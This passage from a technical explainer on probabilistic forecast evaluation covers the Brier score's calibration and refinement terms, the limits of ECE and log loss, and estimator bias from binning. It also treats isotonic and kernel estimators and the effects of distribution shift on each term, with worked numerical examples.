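| Refinement term | 0.25 | 0.1275 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.1375 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the bold one is overconfident by ten percentage points, yet the bold one has a much better Brier score. This order would hold even if the bold forecaster claimed certainty every time. Its calibration term would rise to $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ and its score to 0.15, still well below the constant forecaster's 0.25.

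### A common misreading

Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, lists "a low Brier score indicates good calibration" among five common mistakes in clinical research. The mistake also appears in machine-learning papers. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the score as running from perfect calibration at 0 to complete miscalibration at 1, although it adds that the score also reflects accuracy. A score of 0 implies perfect calibration on the test cases, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster of a yes-or-no event can score anything up to 0.25.

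The scikit-learn developers caution in the *Probability calibration* section of their user guide that a model with worse calibration can have a lower Brier score if it discriminates much better. They consider the score of limited use for assessing calibration unless one computes its terms separately.

Comparing scores across datasets makes the problem worse. Hoessly fitted one model of osteoporosis and one of smoking to US health survey data, treated the fitted risks as the true ones, and simulated outcomes from them. Forecasts that matched the smoking risks exactly had a median Brier score of 0.168, while osteoporosis forecasts that were ten percentage points too high had a median of 0.064. Only 7% of the people surveyed had osteoporosis, so forecasting 7% for everybody would have scored about 0.065, barely worse than the biased model.

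Brier scores from two datasets may not be comparable even when the class proportions are equal. In two of Hoessly's simulated populations, the event occurred in half of all cases. Where most risks were near 0.5, perfect forecasts scored 0.200. Where risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, noisy forecasts scored 0.179, which is better. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same cases. A corrupted copy of a test set has the same labels as the original, but its images are harder to classify, so a rise in the score may not come from miscalibration.

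Even on the same cases, forecasts with equal Brier scores can differ in calibration. In the population with evenly spread risks, Hoessly tested one set of forecasts that were always 0.1 too high and another that were 0.1 too high or too low at random, with both sets capped at 0 and 1. Both had a median score of 0.176. In the random set, half of the cases given 0.6 have a true risk of 0.5 and half have a true risk of 0.7, so about 60% turn out positive, as forecast. The calibration term works out at about 0.009 for the forecasts that were always too high and 0.001 for the random ones, whose errors are nearly all grouping loss.

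### When the answer is yes

The model with the lower Brier score also has the lower calibration term if and only if its advantage in total score is larger than its advantage in refinement. The bold forecaster's refinement term is lower by 0.1225, but its Brier score is lower by only 0.1125, so its calibration term is higher by 0.01.

If two models have equal refinement terms, the difference between their Brier scores equals the difference between their calibration terms. For a yes-or-no event, this happens when a one-to-one mapping turns one model's forecasts into the other's, as in some comparisons of a model before and after recalibration. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) concludes more broadly that the Brier score can be used for relative assessment of calibration. The table above is a counterexample, because even a relative assessment can be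 wrong when refinement differs.

Some disagreement about whether the Brier score measures calibration is only about definitions. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) uses "calibration loss" for the calibration term plus grouping loss, which equals the mean squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities. For models that use the same inputs, a lower expected Brier score always means a lower loss of this kind, so the Brier score does measure calibration under this definition, though not under the usual one. Suppose the bold forecaster's answers capture everything the inputs reveal, so that the true probability of "yes" is always 0.85 or 0.15. The constant forecaster is then off by 0.35 every time, and its calibration loss in this sense is 0.1225, against 0.01 for the bold one.

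A low Brier score also limits miscalibration, because the refinement term can't be negative. With a score of 0.01, the calibration term is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of ten percentage points. For rare events, this limit is too loose to be of much use. The osteoporosis score of 0.064 allows a gap of 25 points, more than three times the average risk.

### What the score has in its favour

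The Brier score measures overall quality, which gives it advantages over a pure calibration measure. On the balanced task, a forecaster that ignores the input can't expect a score below 0.25, which is far from the best value of 0. A forecaster also gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes this benefit of proper scores as implicitly enforcing "honest and careful forecasts".

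The Brier score also needs no bins, since it is computed directly from each forecast and its outcome. This avoids an instability that *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) illustrates with two equally common inputs and a forecast of 0.5 for both. Suppose the event never happens for the first input and always happens for the second. The forecast of 0.5 is then perfectly calibrated. If the forecasts change to 0.49 for the first input and 0.51 for the second, ECE without binning jumps from 0 to 0.49, because the two inputs no longer share a forecast. The Brier score moves only from 0.25 to 0.2401. Its calibration term also jumps, from 0 to 0.2401, but its refinement term drops from 0.25 to 0. The instability affects any measure that groups cases by their exact forecast, but it cancels in the total Brier score.

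### The case for ECE and how to defeat it

ECE measures only the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in units of probability. The bold forecaster's ECE of 0.10 means that its confidence is ten percentage points off, which can't be worked out from its Brier score of 0.1375 alone. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes this argument for ECE and adds that ECE always lies between 0 and 1, while log loss can be arbitrarily large. For a user who only wants to know whether a stated 95% can be taken literally, ECE ranks the two forecasters correctly and the Brier score does not.

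The same textbook describes a way to cheat by keeping all of a classifier's predictions and replacing every confidence with the classifier's overall accuracy. This leaves accuracy unchanged and makes ECE zero, which could win a benchmark that ranks models on those two numbers. The trick shows up in the Brier score, as it did in the earlier example when all 100 predictions received a confidence of 0.72.

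A related trick works on classwise ECE, which compares forecasts and frequencies for each class separately. *Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a very high temperature pushes every probability towards $1/K$. In a balanced test set each class also makes up $1/K$ of the cases, so classwise ECE approaches zero. With ten classes and 90% accuracy, the same model's ordinary ECE would approach 0.8, because its confidence would be only about 10%. The paper recommends always reporting a proper score next to classwise ECE.

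These tricks give more reason to doubt a low ECE than a high one. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that a very high ECE still indicates that something is wrong with a model's probabilities.

### Brier score or log loss?

Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how it penalizes confident errors. The table shows the penalty for a single wrong answer, and the bold forecaster's average score if it claimed more confidence but stayed 85% accurate.

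| Stated confidence | One error: Brier | One error: log loss | Average at 85% accuracy: Brier | Average at 85% accuracy: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 3.00 | 0.1375 | 0.493 |
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | 4.61 | 0.1471 | 0.699 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 9.21 | 0.1500 | 1.382 |

Raising the confidence of a wrong prediction from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases its Brier penalty by 2% and doubles its log loss. The constant forecaster has a log loss of 0.693, so it beats the bold forecaster on log loss once the bold forecaster's confidence reaches 99%, though it never does on the Brier score.

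The reason becomes clearer if one thinks of people who act on the forecasts. Suppose someone acts whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold $\theta$. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* explains, this is the rational policy when the costs of a false alarm and a missed event are in the ratio $\theta$ to $1-\theta$. If the event happens after a forecast of $p$, everyone with a threshold above $p$ misses it. Adding up their costs gives

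$$\int_p^1 (1-\theta)\, d\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2,$$

which is half the Brier penalty. The Brier score thus gives equal weight to every threshold. Weighting each threshold by $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$ instead turns the integral into $-\log p$. Log loss gives most of its weight to people who act on very small risks or require near-certainty.

Considering the risk at which people should act helps answer an objection in *The problem with the Brier score*. If an event has a true probability of 10%, forecasts of 0% and 25% have expected Brier scores of 0.1 and 0.1125, so the forecast that rules the event out scores better. The paper regards this as a mistake. Log loss gives the 0% forecast an infinite expected penalty. Which forecast is better depends on the user's threshold for acting. The 0% forecast harms people who should act on a risk of 5%, while the 25% forecast causes needless action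 by people whose threshold is 20%. If thresholds are spread evenly, the needless action does more harm. For a rare and disastrous event, people with low thresholds matter most, so log loss is the better choice. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) also recommends log loss where extreme errors could have extreme consequences.

The same difference explains why the Brier score is insensitive to rare classes. If a class has a true probability of 1% and the model predicts 0.01%, the expected Brier score rises by only 1%, from 0.0099 to 0.0100, while the expected log loss rises from 0.056 to 0.092. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the general result that a small error of $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon^2$ to the expected Brier score, whatever the true probability $q$, and about $\varepsilon^2 / (2q(1-q))$ to the expected log loss. The increase in log loss is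 therefore roughly 25 times as large when $q$ is 1% as when it is 50%.

Log loss also penalizes overconfidence more than equal underconfidence. When the true probability is 0.9, forecasts of 0.85 and 0.95 each raise the expected Brier score by 0.0025, but the expected log loss rises by 0.011 for the 0.85 forecast and 0.021 for the 0.95 forecast. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, for yes-or-no events, log loss generally penalizes the less extreme of two forecasts less when both are equally far from the true probability.

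A few confident errors can dominate the average log loss. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that AI agents' confidences can cluster near 0 and 1. The paper clips probabilities to between $10^{-6}$ and $1 - 10^{-6}$ before computing log loss, which caps the penalty at 13.8. If a model were wrong with complete certainty in 1% of cases, those cases would add 0.138 to its average log loss with a limit of $10^{-6}$ and 0.276 with a limit of $10^{-12}$. The choice of limit, which many papers don't mention, could therefore affect how two models compare.

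### Better calibration, worse ranking

Label smoothing, a training method that moves a little probability from the correct class to the others, can affect calibration and refinement differently. In *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2021) trained VGG-16, by then an old image network, with label smoothing and similar methods. They measured refinement by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means confidence is useless for spotting errors. The results are averages over three runs, with 15 bins for ECE.

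| Dataset and training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 72.1% | 19.1% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100, label smoothing | 72.9% | 5.8% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ranking loss | 71.5% | 12.5% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.0% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 93.1% | 7.4% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ranking loss | 93.1% | 1.9% | 92.6% |

On CIFAR-100, label smoothing cut ECE by more than two thirds but made confidence a poorer guide to which predictions were wrong. On CIFAR-10, it made both measures worse. The ranking loss, which trains a network to give correct predictions higher confidence than wrong ones, improved both measures on both datasets, so improving one does not have to worsen the other. Singh and colleagues report no Brier scores, so the net effect of label smoothing is unknown.

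They also derive a linear relation in which ECE falls as AUROC rises, assuming a single bin and an overconfident network. The derivation fails even under those assumptions. With one bin, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy, and shuffling the confidences among the predictions can greatly reduce AUROC without changing either. Their formula for accuracy also gives about 56% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which was 93% accurate. The experiments are better evidence than the theory, which the label smoothing result on CIFAR-100 contradicts.

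Later work supports the experimental finding. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that label smoothing consistently made networks worse at rejecting their own errors across a range of large tasks and architectures. They attribute this to label smoothing lowering the highest logit more when a prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong.

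### What to report together

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers and state how likely each answer is to be correct. The paper sets a sensible example by using the Brier score and log loss as its main measures, with ECE and AUROC as secondary ones, so that a constant forecaster can't look strong. AUROC, like ECE, shouldn't be used alone, because any strictly increasing transformation of the confidences leaves it unchanged, however badly calibrated the result.

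A good minimum is to report accuracy, the Brier score and its calibration term on the same cases, and to state the score's convention and the grouping method. ECE helps readers who want the gap in percentage points. Log loss is worth adding, along with any clipping limit, when rare classes or tiny probabilities matter. AUROC shows whether confidence helps to find errors, but it can't replace accuracy. The constant and the bold forecaster both have an AUROC of 50% because each gives all its answers the same confidence.

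Reports of a Brier score should include the score of a constant forecast on the same cases. In Afrin and Shihab's main experiments, the graders' unadjusted probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored.

If one model has the lower calibration term and another has the lower Brier score, the second has better refinement. It is usually the better choice if labelled data from the intended setting are available to recalibrate it. For example, changing the bold forecaster's 95% predictions to 85% would lower its Brier score to 0.1275.

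## How is the calibration term estimated from a finite test set?

The Brier score of a test set is the average of one penalty per case. The calibration term is harder to estimate because networks rarely repeat a confidence exactly, so most forecasts have only one observed outcome. Any estimate therefore has to pool cases with similar forecasts or assume something about how the outcome frequency changes with the forecast.

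### Binning and its two errors

Analysts usually sort the predictions into bins, such as 15 intervals of equal width, and average the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the cases.

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds equal numbers of predictions at 0.82 and 0.88, and the 0.82s are right 92% of the time and the 0.88s 78%. Every confidence is off by ten percentage points, so the true calibration term is 0.01. But the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the binned estimate is zero. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) cites two proofs from 2019 that fixed bins can only understate the error, even with unlimited data.

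Bins with few cases create miscalibration that isn't there. Let bin $b$ hold $n_b$ of the $N$ cases, with average confidence $p_b$ and a true accuracy of $q_b$. The observed accuracy $o_b$ varies around $q_b$ with variance $q_b(1-q_b)/n_b$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(p_b - o_b)^2] = (p_b - q_b)^2 + \frac{q_b(1-q_b)}{n_b}.$$

Weighting the bin by $n_b/N$ cancels the $n_b$, and the whole calibration term comes out too high by

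$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_b q_b(1-q_b).$$

With 15 bins, 500 cases and $q_b(1-q_b) = 0.16$ in every bin, the excess is about 0.005. With 10,000 cases it is 0.00024. The refinement term is too low by the same amount, because $o_b(1-o_b)$ is lower than $q_b(1-q_b)$ by $q_b(1-q_b)/n_b$ on average. The two errors cancel, so the total score is unaffected.

Hallenbeck's 123 rain forecasts show both errors. His ten-bin table gives a calibration term below 0.004. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who issued the same forecasts would average about 0.013 from chance alone, so the table is not evidence of miscalibration, even though it rained more often than forecast in seven of the nine occupied bins. Silva Filho and colleagues also regroup the forecasts into two bins, but judge that this loses too much information. In the lower bin, the average forecast is 28% and it rained 29% of the time, which hides the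 eight-point gap in the 40–49% range.

ECE has a larger bias because it averages absolute gaps. In a perfectly calibrated bin, chance produces an average gap of about $0.8\sqrt{q_b(1-q_b)/n_b}$. With 500 cases spread evenly over 15 bins and $q_b(1-q_b)$ again equal to 0.16, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.055. With 10,000 cases, it would still be about 0.012.

The bias in ECE also shrinks as the true gap grows. By Gruber and Buettner's approximation, a true gap of 0.10 in each of these bins would produce an estimate of about 0.105. If recalibration then removed the gap entirely, the estimate would fall only to 0.055, which is half the true improvement.

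### Variation inside the bins

Binning also breaks the exact split, which requires identical forecasts within each group. Early studies grouped cases by the exact forecast issued, but, as Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008) point out in *Two extra components in the Brier score decomposition*, forecasters now commonly use bins. Two further terms then appear. Within one bin, with $p$ for the individual forecasts and $y$ for the outcomes,

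$$\text{BS}_b = (p_b - o_b)^2 + o_b(1-o_b) + \text{var}_b(p) - 2\,\text{cov}_b(p, y).$$

The variance term raises the Brier score when forecasts within the bin differ, and the covariance term lowers it if the higher forecasts come true more often. In the bin with forecasts of 0.82 and 0.88, the variance is 0.0009 and the covariance is −0.0021, because the higher forecast comes true less often. Together the two terms add 0.0009 − 2(−0.0021) = 0.0051. The bin's Brier score is therefore 0.1326, while the binned calibration and refinement terms add up to 0.1275.

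The within-bin terms are usually small. Forecasts spread evenly over a bin of width 0.1 have a variance of 0.0008, but that is about 40% of the 0.002 calibration term that Perez-Lebel and colleagues found for ConvNeXt Large on corrupted images. Authors who compute refinement as the Brier score minus the binned calibration term include the within-bin terms in it without mentioning them.

### Subtracting the noise

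Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard decomposition gives biased estimates of the terms one would get from a large sample. Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, finds that the decomposition is too optimistic about the score a forecaster could reach through recalibration, which means that it understates the refinement term.

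A simple correction follows from the formula above. Within a bin, $o_b(1-o_b)/(n_b-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of the noise in the squared gap, so the analyst subtracts it:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(p_b-o_b)^2 - \frac{o_b(1-o_b)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

In the earlier example, with 60 predictions at confidence 0.9 and 40 at 0.6, the plain calibration term was 0.006. If those predictions are a sample from a larger population, the correction lowers the term to 0.0019, so about two thirds of the apparent miscalibration is what we would expect from chance.

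The corrected estimate can be negative, and it varies more from sample to sample. It needs at least two cases per bin and still does not detect miscalibration that cancels out within a wide bin.

Two cases are necessary because the refinement term contains the square of an unknown frequency, and an unbiased estimate of a square requires two independent outcomes at the same forecast. Continuous forecasts provide only one, so the calibration term of a proper score has no unbiased estimator in general, as Gruber and Buettner note.

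### Isotonic regression instead of chosen bins

The number of bins can matter a great deal. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers: Reliability diagrams and score decompositions revisited*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different reliability diagrams. With 10 bins, a bin with few forecasts produced a sharp spike near a forecast of 0.25.

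CORP instead determines the bins from the data, assuming only that the frequency of the event never falls as the forecast rises. It uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each outcome, 0 or 1, as its own group. The algorithm merges neighboring groups whenever the first has a higher event frequency than the second, until the frequencies no longer decrease.

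Suppose five forecasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so those two cases merge into a group with a frequency of 0.5. The recalibrated forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The Brier score is 0.152 for the original forecasts, 0.100 for the recalibrated ones and 0.240 for a constant forecast of 0.6, the overall frequency.

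CORP defines the terms as differences between these scores. The calibration term is $0.152 - 0.100 = 0.052$, the resolution is $0.240 - 0.100 = 0.140$, and the uncertainty term is 0.240. Siegert (2017) had shown in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the classical terms are differences of this kind. With isotonic regression as the recalibration method, the split is exact, works for every proper score and never produces a negative term. It also agrees with the classical split when forecasts repeat and their observed frequencies are already in the same order as the forecasts.

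Dimitriadis and colleagues report these values for Niamey, counting only the probability of rain:

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Extended climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

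In Niamey, the European ensemble, which the paper calls world-leading, scored worse than a constant forecast. It had the second-best resolution, so its poor score was mostly due to poor calibration.

CORP has two weaknesses. First, its isotonic regression removes any real decrease in frequency as the forecast rises. In the bin with forecasts of 0.82 and 0.88, it would merge the two groups and report a calibration term of 0.0051 instead of 0.01. Second, CORP fits the recalibration to the same cases it scores. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) defends this for a diagnostic tool, as opposed to a recalibrated model that someone intends to use. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have produced the five outcomes above, so the 0.052 may be entirely noise.

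Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add consistency bands to the diagram. They simulate outcomes from the stated probabilities, so the forecasts are calibrated by construction, and refit the curve to each simulated set. At each forecast value, the band covers the range that contains 90% of these refitted curves. If the original curve leaves the band, that is evidence of miscalibration. The bands assume the cases are independent, or at least exchangeable.

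In their simulations, which used calibrated forecasts, CORP estimated the frequencies more accurately than binning at every sample size. For continuous forecasts, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2/3}$. Binning can match that rate if the number of equally filled bins grows as $N^{1/3}$, but with a fixed number of bins its error does not approach zero as $N$ grows.

### Kernel estimators

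Kernel density estimators replace bins with weights. To estimate the accuracy at a confidence of 0.87, they give a prediction at 0.86 almost full weight and one at 0.70 almost none. This removes the jumps at bin edges, but the user still has to choose how quickly the weights decrease with distance, and a poor choice leads to the same two errors as bins that are too wide or too narrow.

For a yes-or-no event, the kernel calibration error multiplies the errors of two cases, $(p_i - y_i)(p_j - y_j)$, weights the product by the similarity of their forecasts, and averages over all pairs. The products cancel on average if the forecasts are calibrated, but the average is positive if similar forecasts err in the same direction. The squared version has an unbiased estimator, which can be negative and takes time proportional to the square of the number of cases. However, it measures something different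 from the Brier calibration term, and its inventors use it mainly to test whether a model is calibrated.

Gruber's doctoral thesis, *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), proposes an estimator for the calibration term of any proper score in classification. The estimator's bias vanishes as the test set grows. The thesis also proposes comparing estimators of squared calibration error by their risk, or expected loss, which would give analysts a basis for choosing between them.

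### Many classes

Multiclass calibration concerns the whole probability vector, not just one number per case such as the confidence, and similar vectors quickly become rare as the number of classes grows. If one rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, three classes allow 66 different vectors, while ten classes allow 92,378, far more than the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Isotonic regression doesn't help directly, because whole vectors have no natural order from low to high. Silva Filho and colleagues note that one has to approximate it by treating the classes in pairs or one against the rest.

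Most papers therefore measure only top-label or classwise calibration, which can miss large errors in the full forecast vector. Gruber and Buettner prove that, for $K$ classes, top-label and classwise errors can both be zero while the root-mean-square calibration error of the full vector is at least $\sqrt{0.99 - 1/K}$, or 0.94 for ten classes. In their construction, all forecasts are close to uniform, but each distinct vector always occurs with the same class. This is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that real networks come close to it.

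The TensorFlow Probability function *tfp.stats.brier_decomposition* groups predictions only by the class with the highest probability. With ten classes there are ten groups, and a "cat" prediction at 0.95 goes into the same group as one at 0.55. If these two confidences are equally common and perfectly calibrated, the group's accuracy is 75%. Comparing each confidence with that accuracy gives a squared gap of 0.04, although the true calibration term is zero. Averaging the confidences before the comparison would correctly give zero here, but it would also give zero if the accuracies were 85% and 65%, when every prediction would be off by ten percentage points.

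The documentation states that the estimation error is of order $K/N$, and that the combined terms may differ from the total Brier score by a similar amount. This can hold only if the forecasts in each group are nearly identical, because the within-group covariance does not shrink as the test set grows. The function's "reliability" is therefore a poor substitute for the calibration term when confidences vary, as they do in almost any network.

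### When the change in score is exact

One quantity needs no bins at all. Suppose a recalibration map $h$ changes every forecast $p$ to $h(p)$ and never sends two different forecasts to the same value. The cases that shared the forecast $p$ then share the forecast $h(p)$, and no others join them. Each group keeps its weight $w_g$ and its outcome frequencies $o_g$. The refinement term is $\sum_g w_g\, e(o_g)$, where $e$ is the entropy of the score, and it does not contain the forecasts. It therefore stays the same, and

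$$\text{score after} - \text{score before} = \text{calibration after} - \text{calibration before}.$$

Gruber and Buettner prove this for every proper score. Both scores on the left are averages over the same cases, so the change in calibration is the average of the case-by-case differences and has an ordinary standard error. This standard error is valid only if the map is fitted on other data.

Temperature scaling meets the condition if the entire probability vector is scored, but with more than two classes it can fail to meet it for the top-label Brier score. In the earlier example, two forecasts both had a confidence of 0.6, and a temperature of 2 changed their confidences to 0.55 and 0.46. Suppose the two forecasts are equally common and are right 70% and 50% of the time, respectively. Before scaling, they form one calibrated group with a top-label score of 0.240. Scaling raises the calibration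 term by 0.012 and lowers the refinement term by 0.010, so the score rises by 0.002 to 0.242, which understates the change in calibration by a factor of six.

Score differences can bracket the calibration term, though its exact value remains unknown. For the lower estimate, the analyst fits a map from old confidences to new ones on half of the labelled cases and scores the other half before and after applying it. No such map can bring the expected score below the refinement term, so the average drop can't exceed the calibration term. CORP overestimates the term when accuracy rises with confidence, because isotonic regression fits the sample at least as well as the true accuracies do. A large difference between the two estimates means that the test set is too small or the map fits poorly.

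### How estimates vary with the size of the test set

Gruber and Buettner tested common estimators on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using test sets of different sizes. The estimators included ECE, classwise and top-label errors with 15 or 100 bins, a bias-corrected version and kernel density estimates. Most estimates depended heavily on test set size. Only the square root of the Brier score and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov error, which compares cumulative confidence with cumulative accuracy and needs no bins, were stable.

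They then measured the improvement from temperature scaling and two other invertible methods. Only the root Brier score gave steady results. The other estimators tended to show larger improvements on larger test sets, and on small ones some gave worse scores after recalibration than before. The ECE formula predicts this pattern, because the bias is greatest when the model is already well calibrated.

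The root Brier score is stable because it is based on a plain average, but it is only an upper bound on the calibration error, and it still includes refinement. The exact result also no longer holds after taking the root. For the earlier bold forecaster, changing 95% to 85% lowers the root of the Brier score by 0.014 but the root of the calibration term by 0.10. The plain Brier score is therefore better for measuring improvement.

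### Comparing levels of corruption

Comparing corruption severities requires the same number of cases at each level. If a researcher tests a model on 10,000 clean images and 500 corrupted ones, the uncorrected calibration term can rise by almost 0.005 even if calibration is unchanged.

The excess also depends on accuracy, so using equal numbers of images at each severity does not make it equal. Suppose each level has 1,000 images in 15 occupied bins, and $q_b(1-q_b)$ averages 0.08 on clean images and 0.20 at the highest severity. Noise then adds 0.0012 to the clean estimate and 0.0030 to the estimate at the highest severity. Lower confidence can also put images in equal-width bins that were previously empty, which adds more noise. Bins with equal numbers of images avoid that problem, but their edges change with severity. Researchers should choose a binning rule before looking at the results,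 apply it at every severity and subtract the noise.

Intervals for the calibration term usually come from the bootstrap, which draws test images at random with replacement and repeats the calculation many times. Corruption benchmarks distort the same photographs at every severity, so each draw should keep all versions of a photograph together. Resampling also adds the binning noise a second time, which pushes the bootstrap values of the calibration term upwards, so their spread is a safer guide to the uncertainty than their average. Simulating outcomes from the model's own confidences, as in the consistency bands, gives the range of values that the same estimator would produce at that severity if the model were perfectly calibrated.

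## What can distribution shift do to each part of the score?

A trained classifier is a fixed function, so the same input always gets the same forecast. When the test data change, the split of the Brier score still holds, but its frequencies now come from the shifted data. Marking those with a prime gives

$$\text{BS}' = \underbrace{\sum_g w'_g (p_g - o'_g)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}'(1-\bar{o}')}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_g w'_g (o'_g - \bar{o}')^2}_{\text{resolution}}.$$

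Shift can change the share of cases that get a given forecast, $w_g$, and how often the event happens among them, $o_g$. The forecast $p_g$ defines the group and stays fixed, so it has no prime. The event's frequency can change because the group now contains different inputs, or because the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. Brier scores for yes-or-no events are again half of Brier's original sum.

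### A different mix of inputs

Suppose a classifier forecasts 0.7 for two kinds of input, and the event happens for 90% of one kind and 50% of the other. If the two kinds are equally common, the event happens 70% of the time overall, so the forecast is calibrated. The table shows the effect of changing only the mix.

| Share of the 90% kind | Observed frequency | Calibration | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
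|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.170 | 0.210 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.0256 | 0.0144 | 0.234 | 0.274 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.0256 | 0.0144 | 0.106 | 0.146 |

Every forecast misses the true probability by 0.2 at any mix, so the calibration term and the grouping loss always add up to 0.04. At the even mix, the errors cancel and the full 0.04 is grouping loss, which a reliability diagram doesn't show. Either change of mix turns 0.0256 of that loss into visible miscalibration. In the last row, calibration gets worse while the Brier score improves, because most cases are now easy to predict.

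A classifier that gave 0.9 to one kind and 0.5 to the other would stay calibrated at every mix. Its score would equal the irreducible loss, so the score would still rise from 0.170 to 0.234 at the harder mix.

A calibrated classifier with little grouping loss may still be unsafe under distribution shift, because the estimate of that loss covers only the kinds of input in the test set. If the test set contains no night photographs, for example, the estimate doesn't measure grouping loss on them. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated very little grouping loss on clean ImageNet images, and their estimate has the same limit. Afrin and Shihab say that predicting performance under covariate shift requires, among other conditions, that the old data cover the new inputs.

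Some shifts in the input distribution do no harm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives an example in which points are drawn uniformly from a square and labelled, with a little noise, by whether they lie inside a quarter circle around one corner. New points are then drawn so that they are concentrated near that corner. A model that has learned the boundary well still works on these points, although a statistical test would easily detect that the inputs have changed.

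### Different class proportions

Suppose a screening model gives 100% to three quarters of the people who are ill and 20% to everyone else. In a group of 100 ill and 100 healthy people, 125 get the 20% forecast and 25 of them are ill, so the model is calibrated. Now suppose a clinic uses the model where only 10% of people are ill, but the features of ill people and of healthy people are distributed as before. Among 1,000 people there, 925 get the 20% forecast, but only 25 of them (2.7%) are ill.

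| | 50% ill | 10% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0 | 0.028 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| Resolution | 0.150 | 0.066 |
| Brier score | 0.100 | 0.052 |
| Skill score | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The Brier score nearly halves even though the model is the same and its main forecast is now far too high. The model's average Brier score is 0.16 for ill people and 0.04 for healthy people, and neither average changes. The overall score is the average of these two values weighted by each group's share of the population, so it falls here because a larger share of people are healthy.

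A skill score corrects for part of this by comparing the model with a constant forecast of the class proportions:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\text{uncertainty}} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{calibration}}{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The Brier skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one that does no better than the constant forecaster. Its fall from 0.60 to 0.42 reflects the deterioration that the Brier score doesn't show. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the constant forecaster has to know the new proportions. A constant forecaster that still forecast 50% at the new clinic would have a Brier score of 0.25 there, as it did before.

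Error rates also change linearly with class proportions, so a shift in those proportions can raise or lower them. Podkopaev and Ramdas built two overlapping clouds of points and used the ideal classifier for data with 25% positives. Their formula gives an error rate of about 13% on such data, 9% if positives fall to 10%, and 30% if they rise to 90%.

Much of the new miscalibration comes from forecasts that are too high on average. At the new clinic, the screening model's average forecast is 26%, while 10% of people are ill. Kull and Flach call the loss from this mismatch adjustment loss. For the Brier score, it is the squared difference between the average forecast and the class proportion. Here it is $0.16^2 = 0.0256$, over 90% of the calibration term. Subtracting 0.16 from every forecast removes the adjustment loss and lowers the score from 0.052 to 0.026. In the earlier example with two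 kinds of input, the entire calibration term of 0.0256 was adjustment loss.

Kull and Flach prove that if the new class proportions are known and the average forecast differs from them, this subtraction always lowers the Brier score, though it can push a forecast below 0 or above 1. For log loss, the method with this guarantee is to multiply each class probability by a weight and rescale. That method can raise the Brier score, as it did in one of their small examples, from 0.470 to 0.474.

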